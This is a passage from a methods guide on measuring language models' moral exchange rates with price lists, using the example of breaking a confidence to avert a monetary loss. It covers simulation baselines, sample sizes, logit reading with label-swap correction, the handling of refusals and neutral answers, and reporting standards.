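The simulation should therefore start from the model's answers to rows presented separately. For each row, the researcher draws simulated answers at the rate the model gave them, assembles the draws into lists, and calculates the elasticity. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the elasticity varies when the rows don't influence each other.

Lapses may be more common in a long prompt than in a short one. Suppose the model breaks the confidence at $100, the lowest row, in 10% of joint answers but never in separate ones. A pull to the middle would make it less likely to break the confidence there, so those answers are probably lapses, and the simulation should include lapses at that rate.

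The rows that appear on both lists allow a check that doesn't require converting row counts into dollars. Suppose the model breaks the confidence at $700 in 85% of 50 answers on list A and 55% of 50 on list B. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 47. Lapses equally common on both lists can't produce that difference, whether the indifference point is $590 or $650.

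#### A separate comparison for list C

Combining all three lists into one elasticity would hide why the switch point moved. If a model is drawn to the midpoint of the range, which is $500 on both A and C, its switch point would differ between A and B but would be the same on A and C, apart from rounding. If it is drawn to the middle row, its switch point would differ in both comparisons.

The baseline elasticity also depends on which lists are compared. A respondent who is stable at $650 and lapses on 10% of rows has an elasticity of 0.11 between A and B but 0.37 between A and C, because half a row on list C covers more of the distance between the middle rows. An elasticity of 0.36 between A and C would therefore not be evidence of a pull in such a respondent. The respondent who aims halfway to the middle row has an elasticity of only 0.42 between A and C. The $500 row distinguishes the two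 respondents much better, since only the halfway respondent's usual answer there differs between the two lists.

### How many answers to collect

If a model's true rate of breaking the confidence on a row is one half, the rate measured from 50 answers has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points for one list and 20 for the difference between two. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 200 answers per list.

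Mikaelson and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in a switch point by simulation. For each row, they move the observed rate slightly towards 50% and draw 50 new answers at that rate. They then refit the curve, and they repeat the drawing and refitting 2,000 times. Without the adjustment, a row with 50 identical answers would appear to have no uncertainty.

This method treats the answers on different rows as independent, but they are not when a model writes all nine in one reply. For joint presentation, the researcher should therefore resample whole replies. If the number of rows on which the model breaks the confidence has a standard deviation of one across replies, 50 replies per list give the elasticity a standard error of about 0.08. The invented result would then have a 95% interval of about 0.20 to 0.52, which excludes the baseline of 0.11 but not the baseline of 0.34.

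If a model changes sides within a single row, its switch point can only move by whole rows, so collecting more answers won't help much. Using several dilemmas helps because their indifference points lie at different distances from the nearest row, so a small pull will move some of those points past a row.

### Reading choice probabilities directly

A researcher can measure some models' choice probabilities without repeated sampling. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. For models with public weights, they read the scores for "A" and "B" directly. For the others, they either used probabilities disclosed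 by the provider or sampled many answers.

Reading the scores removes sampling error, but the labels can still influence the choice. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all its answers on one of the two letters. They corrected for this by asking each question again with the labels swapped. If Δ*u* is the score for "A" minus the score for "B", the corrected preference for the option first labelled A is

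Δ*z* = ½(Δ*u* − Δ*u*_swapped).

Suppose that at $700 the gap is 1.5 when "A" means breaking the confidence and 0.3 when "A" means keeping it. The model leans towards "A" in both cases, but the corrected gap is 0.6 in favour of breaking, which gives breaking a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or 65%.

A researcher should also record how much probability falls outside the two labels. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was about a quarter. Some of that may be harmless formatting, but some could be the start of a refusal.

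Scores can reveal an influence too small to change the answer. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, and the relative odds of those two changed in every model. On their index, where 1 means no change, Claude 4.6 Sonnet was at about 0.5, meaning the odds changed by a factor of three. Such a change would turn an even choice into a 75% preference but only reduce a 99% preference to about 97%. The experiment did not use a price list, but it supports looking for the effect of other options near the switch point, where the choice is close to even.

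In joint presentation, the first token answers only the first row, and the model's later answers may depend on its earlier ones. One solution is to show the whole list but ask for the answer to only one row. This takes nine prompts per list, but it separates the effect of the other stakes from any tendency to make the nine answers consistent. It doesn't work for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning. In that case, the researcher must sample responses.

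### Refusals, neutral answers and missing switch points

Excluding refusals can bias the comparison if a model refuses more often in one version of the prompt. In a scenario about its own autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when Mikaelson and colleagues put the gamble first and 1% of the time when they put the sure option first. Dropping those refusals would mean that nearly all the remaining answers came from the prompts with the sure option first, so swapping the options would no longer cancel a position bias.

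A safer approach is to calculate the result twice, counting every refusal first as keeping the confidence and then as breaking it. Suppose a model breaks the confidence in 30 of 50 answers at $700, keeps it in 10 and refuses in 10. Dropping the refusals gives a breaking rate of 75%, but the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how the refusals are counted. If a difference between lists disappears somewhere within such a range, the refusals could explain it.

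Forcing a choice raises a different problem, since a model may have no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare pairs of abstract values and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral. The researchers ranked the values by the models' abstract comparisons and by their choices in concrete dilemmas, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices remained.

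The main test should force a choice so that every row produces comparable data. A second run should allow a neutral answer. If neutral answers cluster around one stake, the model probably has an indifference point there. If they are equally common at $100 and $1,700, the switch point in the forced-choice test may reflect the list more than any preference.

The experiment also needs a rule for choice rates that fall as the stake rises. Mikaelson and colleagues count a reversal when the rate falls between neighbouring rows by more than 5 percentage points and more than 2.25 standard errors. With 50 answers per row, a fall from 60% to 40% would not count. If a dilemma shows a reversal on one list, the researcher should exclude it from the comparison on every list, so that all lists cover the same dilemmas, and report the exclusion.

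If a model never switches on either list, the researcher can't calculate its list elasticity and needs higher or lower stakes. If it switches on only one, the result still limits what the elasticity can be. For example, a model that switches at $850 on list A but keeps the confidence on every row of list B has a switch point above $1,700 on B, so its elasticity is at least ln(1,700/850) / ln(1.8), or about 1.2.

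### From results to conclusions

In the table, a shift means a change in the switch point that is larger than the simulated baseline and also appears in the answers to shared rows. The second condition does not apply when rows are presented separately, because the answers to shared rows are then identical by design.

| Result | Likely conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only in joint presentation | The other rows change the model's choices | Compare A with C to find which feature matters |
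| Similar shift in joint and separate presentation | The estimate depends on the rows tested, or the separate prompts reveal the range | Refit using only the shared rows, and check the prompts for hints |
| Joint shift between A and B but not between A and C | The model responds to the span, perhaps through the range midpoint or the highest stake | Change the highest stake while keeping the middle row fixed |
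| Joint shifts between A and B and between A and C | The model responds to the middle row, the rank of the stakes or their average | Shuffle the rows, or say that a computer drew the stakes at random |
| Joint shift between A and C but not between A and B | No simple pull to the middle, because the middle row differs in both comparisons | Repeat with new dilemmas and look for a fault in the baseline |
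| No shift | No sign that the list matters, within the precision of the test | Report the largest elasticity that the data allow |

A shift in the switch point is especially suspect when the rows are presented separately. The prompts for shared rows are the same for every list, so any difference between the estimated switch points must come from the other rows or from the fitting method.

If the switch point is lower on list B than on list A, the cause could be focusing, since that theory gives money more weight when its range is wider, but it is not a pull to the middle. If the switch point on the charity question shifts too, that would suggest that the model is misreading the list, because $650 has the same value on both sides of the choice.

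### Correcting an estimate

A researcher can adapt the row term that Beauchamp and colleagues used for people to a language model. Let *X*ᵢ be the stake in row *i*, counting from the lowest stake, and let *p* be the indifference point. In joint presentation, the log odds of breaking the confidence are

*z*ᵢ = *a* · ln(*X*ᵢ/*p*) + *d* + *c*(*i* − 5),

and in separate presentation they are just *a* · ln(*X*ᵢ/*p*). The parameter *a* sets how sharply the model responds to the stake. A positive *c* makes it more likely to keep the confidence on low rows and to break it on high ones, which pulls the switch towards row 5. If the lapse rate is *e*, the probability of breaking the confidence on row *i* is

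*e* + (1 − 2*e*) / (1 + exp(−*z*ᵢ)).

The parameter *d* is the general effect of being on a list. The original method assumed it was zero, but here the researcher can estimate it because the same model also answers every row separately. The separate answers show what the model chooses without the other rows, though they may not be its true preference.

With *d* and *e* set to zero, the invented switch points of $560 and $690 give *p* ≈ $604 and *c*/*a* ≈ 0.127. At these values, the language model treats a $700 loss like a loss of about $900 shown alone when it is row 7 of list A, and like one of about $617 when it is row 4 of list B. If we assume instead that the language model aims a fixed fraction of the way to the middle row, the indifference point is $589 rather than $604, so the exact formula makes little difference here.

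The researcher can test the correction on list C by leaving that list out of the fit. With *a* = 4.4, which roughly matches the invented answers at $700, the model should break the confidence at $500 about 30% of the time on list A and 57% on list C. If the two rates are equal, the row term describes the wrong effect, and the pull may be towards the range midpoint.

#### When the correction fails

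The correction becomes unreliable as the elasticity approaches 1, because the switch point then contains little information about the preference. At an elasticity of 0.9, a 5% error in the switch point becomes an error of more than 60% in the indifference point. The correction also fails if the list changes the preference itself, for instance if very large losses lead the model to give less weight to breaking a confidence. The indifference point then differs between lists, and no single *p* fits both.

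An existing estimate from one list is harder to correct. A person's risk preferences link their answers to different gambles, but different moral dilemmas have no such common parameter. The amount at which a model would break a confidence doesn't determine the amount at which it would break a promise, so each new dilemma adds another unknown indifference point. The researcher needs at least one dilemma on two lists, or separate answers from the same model.

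Borrowing the strength of the pull from another study is risky because a different model or wording could change it, just as a different group of people could. Beauchamp and colleagues warn that their estimates apply only to their experiment. If the original model is no longer available, the researcher can still show how much the result depends on the assumed strength. For example, a switch point of $700 on list A implies an indifference point of $700 if the elasticity is zero and nearly $850 if it is 0.36.

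### What to report

A published exchange rate should come with the full lists, the prompt wording, and the switch point for each list, presentation and row order. Readers also need the exact model version, the number of answers per row, the lapse rate, and the number of refusals and missing switch points. Another researcher could then rebuild the baseline and judge whether a shift exceeds it.

The main result should be the range of exchange rates that the lists imply. If the invented model switched at $560 on list A, $690 on list B and $480 on list C, it would break one confidence to avert a loss of between $480 and $690, depending on the list. The average of the three, $577, would also depend on the choice of lists, and adding another list like B would raise it. A corrected estimate such as $604 can appear beside the range, along with its assumptions.
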